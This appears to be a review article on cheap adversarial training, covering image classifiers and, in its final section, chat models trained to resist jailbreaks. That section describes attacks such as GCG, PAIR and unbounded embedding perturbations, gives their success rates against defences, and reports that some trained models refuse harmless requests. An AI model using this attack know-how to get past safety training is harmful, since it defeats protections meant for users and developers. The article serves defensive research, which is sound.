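*Defense That Attacks* tested the idea on ImageNet with free-trained networks. It used four small designs as sources and eight larger ones as targets, each with ordinary and with free training. The designs included both convolutional networks and vision transformers. The attack follows the average gradient along a path from a black image to the real one, which transfers better between designs than PGD does, and its budget was 16/255. Each figure is an average over 32 pairs of networks:

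| Source | Free-trained target | Ordinary target |
|---|---|---|
| Free-trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Replacing an ordinary source with a free-trained one lowered the accuracy of free-trained targets by 35 points and that of ordinary targets by only 6, so the main danger is to other hardened networks. The pattern held when the source was a convolutional network and the target a transformer, or the reverse. *Defense That Attacks* suggests that adversarial training leads different networks to rely on similar features and therefore share weaknesses.

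Comparing the two columns is less safe. Hardened networks have lower clean accuracy, so the 13.2% doesn't prove that they are more fragile than ordinary networks under this attack. The attack's budget of 16/255 is also well beyond what a free-trained ImageNet network was trained to resist, which is typically 2/255 or 4/255.

At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, transferred attacks do less harm than attacks that use the target's own weights. Liu and colleagues tested three hardened networks on adversarial examples made from one another, and accuracy fell 7 to 17 points below its clean level. The worst transferred attack on one network cut its accuracy from 89.7% to 74.9%, while an attack using its own weights cut it to 59.4%.

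The results of the two transfer studies conflict on which networks make good sources. PGD-7 training produced a poor source on CIFAR-10, while free training, which aims at the same kind of robustness, produced good ones on ImageNet. The studies used different attacks, images and budgets, and neither compared free and multi-step training directly. Perhaps moderately robust networks make the best sources. The universally trained network was only 17.2% accurate under a per-image attack on its own weights, so it differed somewhat from an ordinary network but was not very robust.

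Releasing a hardened model mainly puts similar models in use elsewhere at risk. If a company publishes a free-trained network and runs a similar one privately, the public network gives attackers a good source of adversarial examples to use against the private one. The company should test the private network on examples built from the public one at a realistic budget. *Defense That Attacks* recommends that evaluations report how well a model's adversarial examples transfer to other models, as well as how well the model resists examples built from other models.

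Keeping such models private would offer limited protection, because an attacker with ordinary training images can use free adversarial training to train an ImageNet network in about two days on four older graphics cards. *Defense That Attacks* has also released all its models and code.

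## How do the methods compare under equal conditions, and how far are they from the best?

With the same network and number of epochs, the best single-step methods come within about half a point of good multi-step training in accuracy under AutoAttack, and they take about 40% as long to train. Free training is five to six points behind. All of these methods are more than 20 points below the most robust CIFAR-10 network, mostly because that network is far larger and was trained on hundreds of millions of generated images.

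### One network, one schedule

Most published figures for fast methods come from different networks, schedules and hardware, so a difference of a few points may not be due to the method. Pan and Yao built the FastAT Benchmark to make these conditions equal. They reimplemented 19 fast methods and two versions of PGD training in one codebase, and trained each for 100 epochs with the same learning rate schedule, batch size and image augmentation. They used an 18-layer network for each dataset and trained it only on images from that dataset's training set.

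During training, they measured accuracy under PGD-10 on images held out from training (1,000 for each CIFAR dataset, 2,000 for Tiny-ImageNet) and kept the checkpoint with the highest score. They repeated everything with three random seeds. The next table shows average results for free training, four single-step methods, and multi-step training with and without weight averaging, all at ε = 8/255. "Robust" means accuracy under AutoAttack.

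| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | Seconds | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust | Tiny-ImageNet clean | Tiny-ImageNet robust | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 75.2% | 44.3% | 1,979 | 49.0% | 21.8% | 36.1% | 13.5% | 8,293 |
| FGSM-RS | 77.7% | 43.1% | 1,902 | 49.0% | 21.4% | 43.9% | 16.3% | 8,129 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 1,941 | 53.2% | 24.9% | 47.5% | 18.8% | 8,163 |
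| FGSM-UAP | 80.6% | 49.4% | 2,552 | 57.8% | 25.8% | 49.4% | 18.9% | 10,994 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 2,605 | 50.5% | 26.6% | 44.8% | 19.9% | 11,463 |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 6,954 | 59.1% | 21.4% | 51.4% | 17.0% | 28,575 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 7,027 | 57.6% | 26.9% | 48.1% | 19.8% | 28,573 |

N-FGSM, which only adds noise to FGSM, achieves higher clean and robust accuracy than free training on all three datasets, in practically the same time. It leads by 3.4 points on both measures on CIFAR-10, and by 11 points of clean accuracy and five of robust accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet. Someone starting a new project would need a special reason to choose free training instead.

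The benchmark's result on Tiny-ImageNet seems to conflict with that of Cheng and colleagues, who found free training with ten replays more robust there than PGD-10 training, at a smaller budget. Free training did better in their work because it overfitted less. The benchmark removes most of that advantage by keeping the best checkpoint and averaging the weights, which both limit overfitting.

LIET has the highest robust accuracy of the low-compute methods in the table, but FGSM-UAP may be the better substitute for multi-step training. On CIFAR-100, FGSM-UAP has the same clean accuracy as PGD with weight averaging and is 1.1 points less robust. LIET comes within 0.3 points of PGD's robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy is seven points lower. The pattern is the same on Tiny-ImageNet, with smaller differences.

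Two fast methods missing from the table compared well on CIFAR-10 but less well on another dataset, which is why it helps to test on more than one. NuAT, which penalises differences between a batch's clean and attacked outputs, was the most robust fast method on CIFAR-10, at 50.1%, but the least robust on CIFAR-100, at 14.4%. Pan and Yao describe the rankings as broadly preserved across datasets, which is true of many methods but clearly not of NuAT. FGSM-RS-CS, a version of FGSM-RS designed to make training progress more smoothly, took 1,824 seconds on CIFAR-10 and reached 48.6%, beating N-FGSM on both time and accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, it was slower than N-FGSM and no more robust.

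Memory use can also determine which method to choose. FGSM-PGI, which stores a perturbation for every training image, needed 18.6 gigabytes on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with about 4.6 each for free training, N-FGSM and LIET.

Pan later reported slightly better results with the method that resets the weights to their average: 50.5% on CIFAR-10, 27.2% on CIFAR-100 and 20.5% on Tiny-ImageNet. The last two are a little above the results for PGD with weight averaging. But Pan tuned the strength of the penalties for each dataset, apparently by comparing AutoAttack scores on the test images, and took the other methods' figures from the benchmark without retuning them. This difference in tuning could easily explain the quarter-point lead on CIFAR-100.

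Cheap and expensive training mostly protect the same images, and the better methods protect a few more. Pan compared which of 500 images survived AutoAttack on 16 networks that hadn't collapsed, and found that the order of difficulty was much the same for all of them, with an average rank correlation of 0.82.

### What weight averaging does to the ranking

The two PGD rows differ only in weight averaging, which raises robust accuracy by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.5 on CIFAR-100, a larger gain than most of the changes to the attack achieve. Averaging lowers clean accuracy by 3.0 and 1.5 points, respectively, and takes about 1% more time on CIFAR-10.

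On CIFAR-10, PGD training without averaging ties with free training and falls behind 14 of the other 18 fast methods, but with averaging it comes first. A paper that compared its own averaged network with a PGD network that had no averaging could therefore report a large gain over multi-step training without having improved the attack.

Pan and Yao most likely used weight averaging for every method except plain PGD training. They write that they applied it to every method, yet they list PGD training both with and without it. Averaging requires memory for a second copy of the weights. On CIFAR-10, plain PGD training used 1.30 gigabytes, while PGD with averaging, FGSM-RS and N-FGSM each used 1.39. The gap was also 0.09 gigabytes on Tiny-ImageNet.

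If so, we can learn little about free training from its tie with plain PGD. The fair comparison is with the averaged version, which is 6.2 points more robust on CIFAR-10, 5.1 on CIFAR-100 and 6.3 on Tiny-ImageNet.

The plain PGD result also seems low. You and Lee, who also kept the best checkpoint, got 48.3% under AutoAttack from PGD-10 training on CIFAR-10, four points above the benchmark's figure. The benchmark's combination of high clean and low robust accuracy is typical of a network trained for too long. Selecting the best checkpoint should have prevented this, so the cause is unclear.

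### Collapses behind steady averages

Plain FGSM training is less dependable than its benchmark result suggests. It reached 37.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, but when Pan repeated the training with the same settings, all three runs collapsed within the first 21 epochs. The benchmark's figure comes from a checkpoint that still had some robustness, which probably explains why its clean accuracy is only 69.2%. The final, unaveraged weights would give almost no protection.

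Pan searched the benchmark's released training curves for collapses, which Pan defined as a fall of more than 30 points in one epoch followed by three epochs below 10%. On CIFAR-10, 11 of the 57 runs with fast methods collapsed. In seven of those 11, the averaged weights did not collapse within the 100 epochs, and in the other four they collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the original drop. Averaging gave less protection on CIFAR-100, where the averaged weights also collapsed in all nine runs that Pan could check.

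Averaging and checkpoint selection take little computation and often turn a failed run into a usable network. But they make a fragile method look like a weak one, which matters because a fragile method may need only a little more noise rather than the better attack that a weak method needs.

Collapsed runs show up as large spreads between seeds. FGSM-RS averaged 43.1% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 5.3 points. Two runs at about 46% and one at 37% would give these figures, and plain FGSM training also got 37% from its rescued checkpoints. ELLE, which adds a penalty to keep the loss close to linear, averaged 32.5% with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. That fits two healthy runs at about 47% and one at 3%. The same arithmetic gives the failed ELLE run about 37% accuracy under PGD-50 and 88% on clean images, so even a 50-step attack missed most of its loss of robustness.

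Selecting checkpoints by PGD-10 can fail in the same way. In one of Pan's experiments, it picked a checkpoint that scored 43.2% on the held-out images but 7.5% under AutoAttack. The FGSM and PGD directions had become almost unrelated in this network (cosine similarity 0.06), so multiplying each checkpoint's score by its cosine similarity would have ruled this one out.

### Equal settings are not equally good settings

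Pan and Yao used a learning rate of 0.1 for every method, which may put free training at a disadvantage. When Wong and colleagues tuned each method separately, free training did best with less than half that rate. Its results also depend on the replay count, which Pan and Yao don't state. I expect better settings would recover some of free training's deficit, but probably not the full 11-point gap in clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet.

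The benchmark covers only 18-layer networks and one perturbation budget. Both limits favour the single-step methods, which are more likely to collapse with wider networks and larger budgets. FGSM-UAP comes within about a point of the best multi-step result at 8/255 but collapses at 16/255.

Chao Pan, the benchmark's first author, also helped design LIET, FGSM-UAP and two variants of FGSM-UAP. This could favor those methods in the comparison, because researchers who reimplement 19 methods know best how to get good results from their own. The code and results are public, so other groups can check them. NuAT and FGSM-PGI, which come from other teams, also do about as well as Pan's methods on CIFAR-10.

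### The distance to the leaders

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, has none of the benchmark's restrictions. In April 2026, its CIFAR-10 list at 8/255 included 98 defended networks, and the best had a robust accuracy of 73.7%. FGSM-RS ranked 82nd and free training 83rd. LIET, with 50.0%, would have ranked around 75th.

The list has changed little lately. Bunzel (2026) found in *VanillaBench* that all 98 entries date from 2018 to 2024. Teams have to submit their networks, so the top entry may not be the best network in existence.

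RobustBench ranks networks by the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has demonstrated, because some defences might become adapted to AutoAttack. This rule decided first place on CIFAR-10. MeanSparse modifies a trained network by adding an operation that suppresses small variations in its internal features. It raised the leading network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.7% to 75.3%, but an attack that accounted for the new operation when computing gradients lowered this to 73.1%, slightly below the unmodified network's accuracy. The same happened with a second CIFAR-10 network and, according to RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list, with the leading network there. Bunzel uses the plain AutoAttack scores and so still calls the modified network the most robust.

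The leaderboard's entries also show where the lead over cheap training comes from. These are all CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench:

| Network | Generated training images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer, best without extra images | none | 85.7% | 52.5% |
| 18-layer | 100 million | 87.4% | 58.5% |
| Wide 28-layer | 100 million | 87.5% | 63.4% |
| Wide 70-layer | 100 million | 88.7% | 66.1% |
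| Wide 70-layer, better image generator | 50 million | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Wide 94-layer | 300 million | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The three networks trained with 100 million generated images come from one paper, *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, so network size probably accounts for most of the 7.6-point difference between the smallest and the largest. The other steps each combine several changes, so they are only a rough guide. Still, LIET is only 2.5 points behind the best 18-layer network trained without extra images and nearly 24 points behind the leader, so using less computation for the attack in training explains very little of the larger gap.

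The leader is also more accurate than the other methods on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, at 93.7%. That is about as accurate as an ordinary 18-layer network, which Bunzel puts at 93.0%, though the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5%. Compared with that 18-layer network, free training in the FastAT Benchmark loses 17.8 points, N-FGSM 14.4, LIET 12.3 and PGD with weight averaging 10.7. Bunzel also compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, and found that robust training lowers clean accuracy by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

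The pattern is similar on ImageNet at 4/255. In May 2026, a large vision transformer ranked first in the model tables that the leaderboard's maintainers published on the Python software site PyPI. It had 78.6% clean accuracy and 59.7% robust accuracy, compared with 55.6% and 26.2% for the 50-layer FGSM-RS network of Wong and colleagues. The best network of the same 50-layer design reached 64.0% and 35.0%. The FGSM-RS network therefore trails by 33.5 points in robust accuracy overall, but by only 8.8 points among networks of the same design.

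### How far more computation can go

Cheap training saves computation, and the leaders spend enormous amounts of it, so it is worth knowing what the extra computation buys. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the network that leads the CIFAR-10 list. They first fitted a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the network and the amount and quality of the data:

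$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B_q}{D^{\beta}}+E_q$$

Here N is the number of weights, D the number of training images and q their quality. The other symbols are constants estimated from training runs with eight networks (6 to 316 million weights) on 5 to 100 million generated images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain with a network and dataset of unlimited size.

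The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures image quality by comparing the statistics of generated and real images, and is zero for a perfect match. With one of the best generators used, which had an FID of 1.76, the remaining loss E was 0.56. The formula predicts 0.48 for perfect images, so better images help even when there is no shortage of them.

Training computation is roughly proportional to N times D. Minimising the loss for a fixed amount of computation C then gives

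$$N\propto C^{0.48},\qquad D\propto C^{0.52}$$

With 100 times the computation, the best network is about nine times as large and is trained on about 11 times as many images. The previous record holder used too large a network and too few images. With the same training computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of the size and raised robust accuracy from 70.7% to 71.6%. Smaller networks also take less computation to use, and the researchers estimate that a network half the best size needs only about 10% more training to reach the same loss.

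Their largest run used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. It processed 500 million images with over 300 million weights, compared with about 5 million images and 11 million weights for a run in the FastAT Benchmark. If computation grows with the number of images times the number of weights, the leader used around 3,000 times as much as the benchmark's multi-step runs and scored about 23 points higher.

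Further gains seem to require even more computation. The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and that approaching this level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics cards. The exact figures are unreliable because they extrapolate over nine orders of magnitude, but they suggest that larger runs of the same kind won't solve the problem.

The 90% limit may be partly due to the test itself. AutoAttack fooled the leading network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, and Bartoldson and colleagues showed these altered images to three members of their team and to GPT-4. Adding each person's correct answers to the network's gave an average accuracy of 90.5%, close to the predicted limit. The researchers judged 727 of the altered images invalid, because the original object was no longer recognisable or the image now seemed to show something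 else. Leaving these out raises the network's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

Three colleagues are a very small sample, and the calculation assumes that people would correctly classify every image that the network did. The result also may not apply to networks trained with less computation. Adversarial examples made against robust networks fool people more easily than those made against weaker ones, so a network with 50% accuracy under attack probably fails on more images that still look clear to people.

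Single-step training could in principle help the leaders too. They use ten attack steps per update, and using one would cut the computation to about a fifth. By the formula, the same computing budget could then support a network and a dataset each a little over twice as large. The leaderboard suggests that this would add only a few points, which training with a weaker attack could easily lose. Bartoldson and colleagues call for more efficient training algorithms, but N-FGSM or LIET would first have to stay stable on networks 30 times as large as those in the benchmark.

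### Do generated images inflate the scores?

Pan and Yao banned generated images from their benchmark partly because they suspect that such images make networks look more robust than they are. They argue that using hundreds of millions of generated images blurs the boundary between training and test images. They cite an earlier paper they wrote with others, which examined how closely the generated images used by RobustBench's leading entries resemble the test images.

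RobustBench marks networks that used additional real photographs as having extra data, but it doesn't mark the leading network, which used 300 million generated images. This is presumably because the image generator learned only from the 50,000 training images and so had no access to the test set.

The scaling results are consistent both with inflation and with the view that more and better data simply makes networks more robust. A lower FID means the generated images are closer to real CIFAR-10 pictures, and therefore probably closer to the test images as well. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a network on generated images alone and got 71.7%, so the generated images contain nearly all the useful information in the real ones. That result is consistent with both explanations too.

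Results with additional real photographs provide some evidence for the second view. Two RobustBench entries from the same paper use the same wide 70-layer design. The one trained without extra images has 57.1% robust accuracy, and the one trained with extra photographs has 65.9%, so more data can evidently add almost nine points without any generator. This doesn't rule out some inflation in the newer scores, since the best network of this design trained with generated images scores nearly five points above that. Testing the leading networks on new photographs of the same ten classes would be more informative than another comparison on the old test set.

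## How have these ideas been adapted to language models?

Researchers have adapted low-compute adversarial training to language models mainly by perturbing embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent pieces of text inside a model. An early method, FreeLB, improves accuracy on ordinary text. Later methods train chat models to keep refusing harmful requests under attack, using far less computation than training on attacks written in text. These later methods work well against the kinds of attack used in the first tests, but newer attacks succeed much more often. The trained models also refuse more harmless requests.

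### Why text is different

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up an embedding for each one. An attacker can't change a token by a small amount, the way a pixel can be changed from 100 to 101. Gradients still show which way to move an embedding to raise the loss, but the new embedding almost never matches a real token. An attacker who needs actual text therefore has to search for suitable tokens. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that this search took 20 minutes per attack on a model with 7 billion weights.

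Swapping one word can also reverse a sentence's meaning, whereas a picture of a frog still shows a frog after a small change to its pixels. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) point out in *FreeLB* that nobody knows how to swap words without changing the correct label unless people check the results. They therefore perturb the embeddings and never produce adversarial text.

### FreeLB: several attack steps, one weight update

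FreeLB fine-tunes a pretrained language model on a particular task. For each batch, the trainer does the following:

1. Add a small random perturbation to the embeddings.
2. Run the batch forward and back once, keeping the gradients for the weights and for the perturbation.
3. Add 1/K of the weight gradient to a running total.
4. Move the perturbation along its own gradient, and shrink it if its Euclidean length exceeds ε.
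5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been K passes, then update the weights once with the total.

Unlike free training, which updates the weights after every pass, FreeLB keeps them fixed until the attack is over. Every attack step therefore uses the current weights, but K passes give only one update. Each update takes K times as much computation as in ordinary training, only one pass less than PGD-K. The attack also yields extra weight gradients without extra passes, which has an effect like making the batch K times as large. The trainer computes the last and probably strongest perturbation after the final weight gradient, so the model never trains on it.

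YOPO also collects weight gradients before updating, but Zhu and colleagues note that its extra first-layer steps add little if that layer is linear, as in the original code. The gradient through a linear layer doesn't change between steps, so several small steps amount to one larger step.

Many language models use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during fine-tuning. If those parts changed at every pass, each attack step would target a different network, so FreeLB keeps the same parts off for all K passes. Doing so raised its score from 69.3 to 71.1 on CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatical. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 67.6.

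FreeLB's main results measure accuracy on ordinary inputs rather than resistance to attacks. On GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, it raised BERT-base's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4. RoBERTa-large's score rose from 88.5 to 88.8, using an ensemble of seven models per task. Gains tended to be larger on tasks with little training data. The score rose by 3.6 points on CoLA, which has 8,500 training examples, and by about 0.4 on a task with 393,000.

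Zhu and colleagues also found that embedding perturbations usually raised the loss less in models trained with FreeLB than in those trained normally or with PGD. They didn't test the models against adversarial text, so this result is only weak evidence about their security. Like universal pyramid training for images, FreeLB uses perturbations mainly to help a model generalise.

### A stored pool of attack strings

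Adversarial training for chat models aims to make them refuse harmful requests, however the requests are worded. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which an attack gets the model to comply. Mazeika and colleagues published HarmBench, a collection of such requests, along with R2D2, a defence that trains the model on attacks written in text.

Building every attack from scratch would take too long, so R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attack strings. Each training step draws eight of them, improves them with five search steps against the current model, and trains on the result. One term of the training loss makes the harmful reply less likely, a second makes a fixed refusal more likely, and a third trains the model on ordinary conversations. Every 50 steps, R2D2 resets a fifth of the pool to keep the strings varied.

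Mazeika and colleagues cite free adversarial training as the source of this idea. Both methods reuse earlier attack progress in later batches, but free training applies each perturbation to an unrelated image next, while each string in the pool stays paired with the same harmful reply. The pool is therefore closer to ATTA's stored perturbations, which are also reset from time to time. Over 500 training steps, each place in the pool gets about 110 search steps on average, though the resets discard some of this work.

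Training took 16 hours on eight A100 cards. GCG, the type of search used in training, succeeded on average 5.9% of the time against the resulting model and 31.8% of the time against Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models at the time. The defence helped less against attacks unlike GCG.

### Training chat models on perturbed embeddings

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced the text search with PGD on embeddings. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), minimises

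$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid e(x)+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y\mid e(x)+\delta)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\big[\log p_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]$$

Here e(x) is the embedded harmful request, ŷ a harmful reply and y a refusal. The perturbation δ is found by taking ten gradient steps that make ŷ more likely, and can move each token's embedding by at most ε. For Mistral-7B, ε was 5% of the average embedding length. The last term trains the model on ordinary requests x′ and their answers y′. Cut-offs in the loss largely stop training from improving the first two terms further once they are good enough.

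A second version, CAPO, leaves out the ordinary conversations. It compares the model's probabilities with those of the original model and aims for a fixed margin between the refusal and the harmful reply, which makes the model less likely to refuse everything.

If forward and backward passes are counted separately, an embedding attack takes 20 passes and R2D2's update of one string takes 2,570. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that, over the whole of training, CAT needs 708 times fewer passes than R2D2, and CAPO 299 times fewer. But they assume that R2D2 trains for 2,000 steps with 32 strings each, whereas the R2D2 paper describes 500 steps with eight strings each. With the R2D2 paper's settings, the savings are about 44-fold and 19-fold. The difference in the cost of renting hardware is smaller still. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, estimate $192 for R2D2 and $20 for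 CAT on models of the same size.

Xhonneux and colleagues tested the models on 40 harmful requests, using GCG and an attack called PAIR that rewords the request. They also checked how many of 40 harmless requests each model answered:

| Model | GCG succeeds | PAIR succeeds | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, original | 25.0% | 40.0% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 5.0% | 40.0% | 65.0% |
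| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.0% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 87.5% | 90.0% | 100.0% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 100.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 75.0% | 87.5% | 100.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 0.0% | 60.0% | 42.5% |

Training on perturbed embeddings clearly also protects against GCG, although the training never used that attack. The protection against reworded requests is much less consistent. The figures are also rough, since Dékány and colleagues measured a success rate of only 7.5% for PAIR against the same R2D2 model. Fine-tuning without any attack gave practically no protection, so the perturbations matter.

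Even one attack step may be enough. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained a small Gemma model with a single step as large as the budget, GCG's success rate fell by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 points for ten steps. The single-step model lost slightly more general ability than the ten-step one. They tested single-step training on only one model and only against GCG, so the result doesn't rule out the kind of collapse seen in single-step training on images.

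Researchers have also tried to reduce the computation each attack step takes. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, use latent adversarial training, which perturbs the numbers inside a model's hidden layers. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, report that eight attack steps account for about two thirds of the computation. They computed the attacks on a copy of the model with some of its neurons removed, and trained only a tiny set of added parameters. This cut computation per training step by 29.6% but moderately reduced robustness. Their models classify text, so the reduction in computation may differ for chat models.

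### The cost in helpfulness

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on these safety measures, so training also has to preserve helpfulness. R2D2 answered only 17 of the 40 harmless requests. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered when testers phrased the request as a polite question. Xhonneux and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which harmful requests are mostly commands.

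Standard benchmarks can miss such refusals because many leave out the fixed template in which a chat model normally receives each message. With the template, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 exam questions and a CAT-trained Zephyr model refused 217, while the original Zephyr refused none.

CAT can also make a model's answers worse. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, trained six models with CAT and had another model compare their answers with those of an older reference model. CAT lowered the share of comparisons won from 91.1% to 77.1% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 91.0% to 15.8% for Mistral-7B.

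*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) introduces WARDEN, which gives more weight to the examples where the attack works best. An example with loss L gets a weight proportional to exp(L/τ), where τ is adjusted during training. If two examples have losses of 1 and 3, the harder one gets 88% of the weight when τ is 1, but only 55% when τ is 10. On Mistral-7B, adding WARDEN lowered the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 44.1% to 20.6% with CAPO and from 10.0% to 5.6% with CAT. On Llama 3 8B, one version of WARDEN lowered the average success rate to zero, but the model then answered only 65% of harmless requests.

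Developers can also adjust the balance between helpfulness and robustness after training. CAT stores its changes to the model in a small set of added weights, and Dékány and colleagues found that scaling these down restores some helpfulness but makes attacks succeed more often.

### Do embedding perturbations cover attacks made in text?

Robustness against attacks on embeddings doesn't guarantee robustness against attacks on text, or the reverse, because each attacker can make changes that the other can't. Zhu and colleagues call their embedding attacker strictly stronger because it can make changes that no text can, but its permitted perturbations don't include every change that text can make. The distance between two token embeddings of average length at right angles to each other would be 28 times the budget used for Mistral-7B. A text attack can also add tokens or reword the whole request.

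The evidence that protection against embedding attacks carries over to token attacks such as GCG is therefore mostly experimental. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between models' losses under embedding attacks and under GCG, but the reported significance level implies that they compared only four models.

Fu and Wang offer a theoretical explanation. They study a simplified language model that sees N worked examples of a regression problem and predicts one more answer. An attacker changes the last M examples by up to ρ each. After training with embedding perturbations of size ε, the expected error under attack satisfies

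$$\text{error}\ \le\ O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

where the σ values measure how much the embedding stretches inputs in different directions. A larger ε lowers the bound, so training on embeddings can help against changes to the input itself. But for a fixed embedding, the trained model's predictions shrink towards zero as ε grows. A model that always predicts zero is immune to attack and also useless, much like a chat model that refuses everything. The inputs in this theory are also continuous, so it doesn't deal with the gap between embeddings and tokens.

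The bound suggests keeping the σ values close together, so Fu and Wang added a penalty to CAT for σ values that are spread out. The share of comparisons won rose from 36.7% to 65.1% for Vicuna-7B but fell from 45.7% to 29.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. They also cut the weight of the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1, so it's unclear how much the penalty contributed.

Later tests showed large gaps in the protection. Dékány and colleagues found that at least one of several text attacks succeeded on 77.5% of harmful requests for R2D2 and on 67.5% to 92.5% for models trained with CAT. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) measured a rate of 88% for a CAT-trained Llama 3 8B, although GCG alone succeeded on only 4%.

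Both teams responded by training on more varied requests. MixAT, the method of Dékány and colleagues, also perturbs the embeddings of reworded requests, and it lowered the worst-case figure to between 7.5% and 25%. It took less total computation than CAT, but only because it trained for 300 steps instead of 760. A version that also trained on GCG strings scored 15% on Llama 3 8B, but 77% when Hu and colleagues tested it with other attacks and requests.

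Hu and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which cover too few of the ways people might naturally phrase a harmful request. Their method generates new requests with a second language model and applies CAT to them. It lowered the worst-case figure on Llama 3 8B to 36%, with about as many needless refusals as CAT. When they trained on the generated requests without perturbing the embeddings, the worst-case figure was 88%, so the perturbations still contribute a great deal.

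Someone who has the model's weights can feed it any embeddings they like instead of text. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit on the perturbation's size, the attack broke every model they tested. This suggests that gradient masking wasn't hiding weaknesses from their embedding attacks, but it also means that the training doesn't protect models with public weights from this kind of attack.
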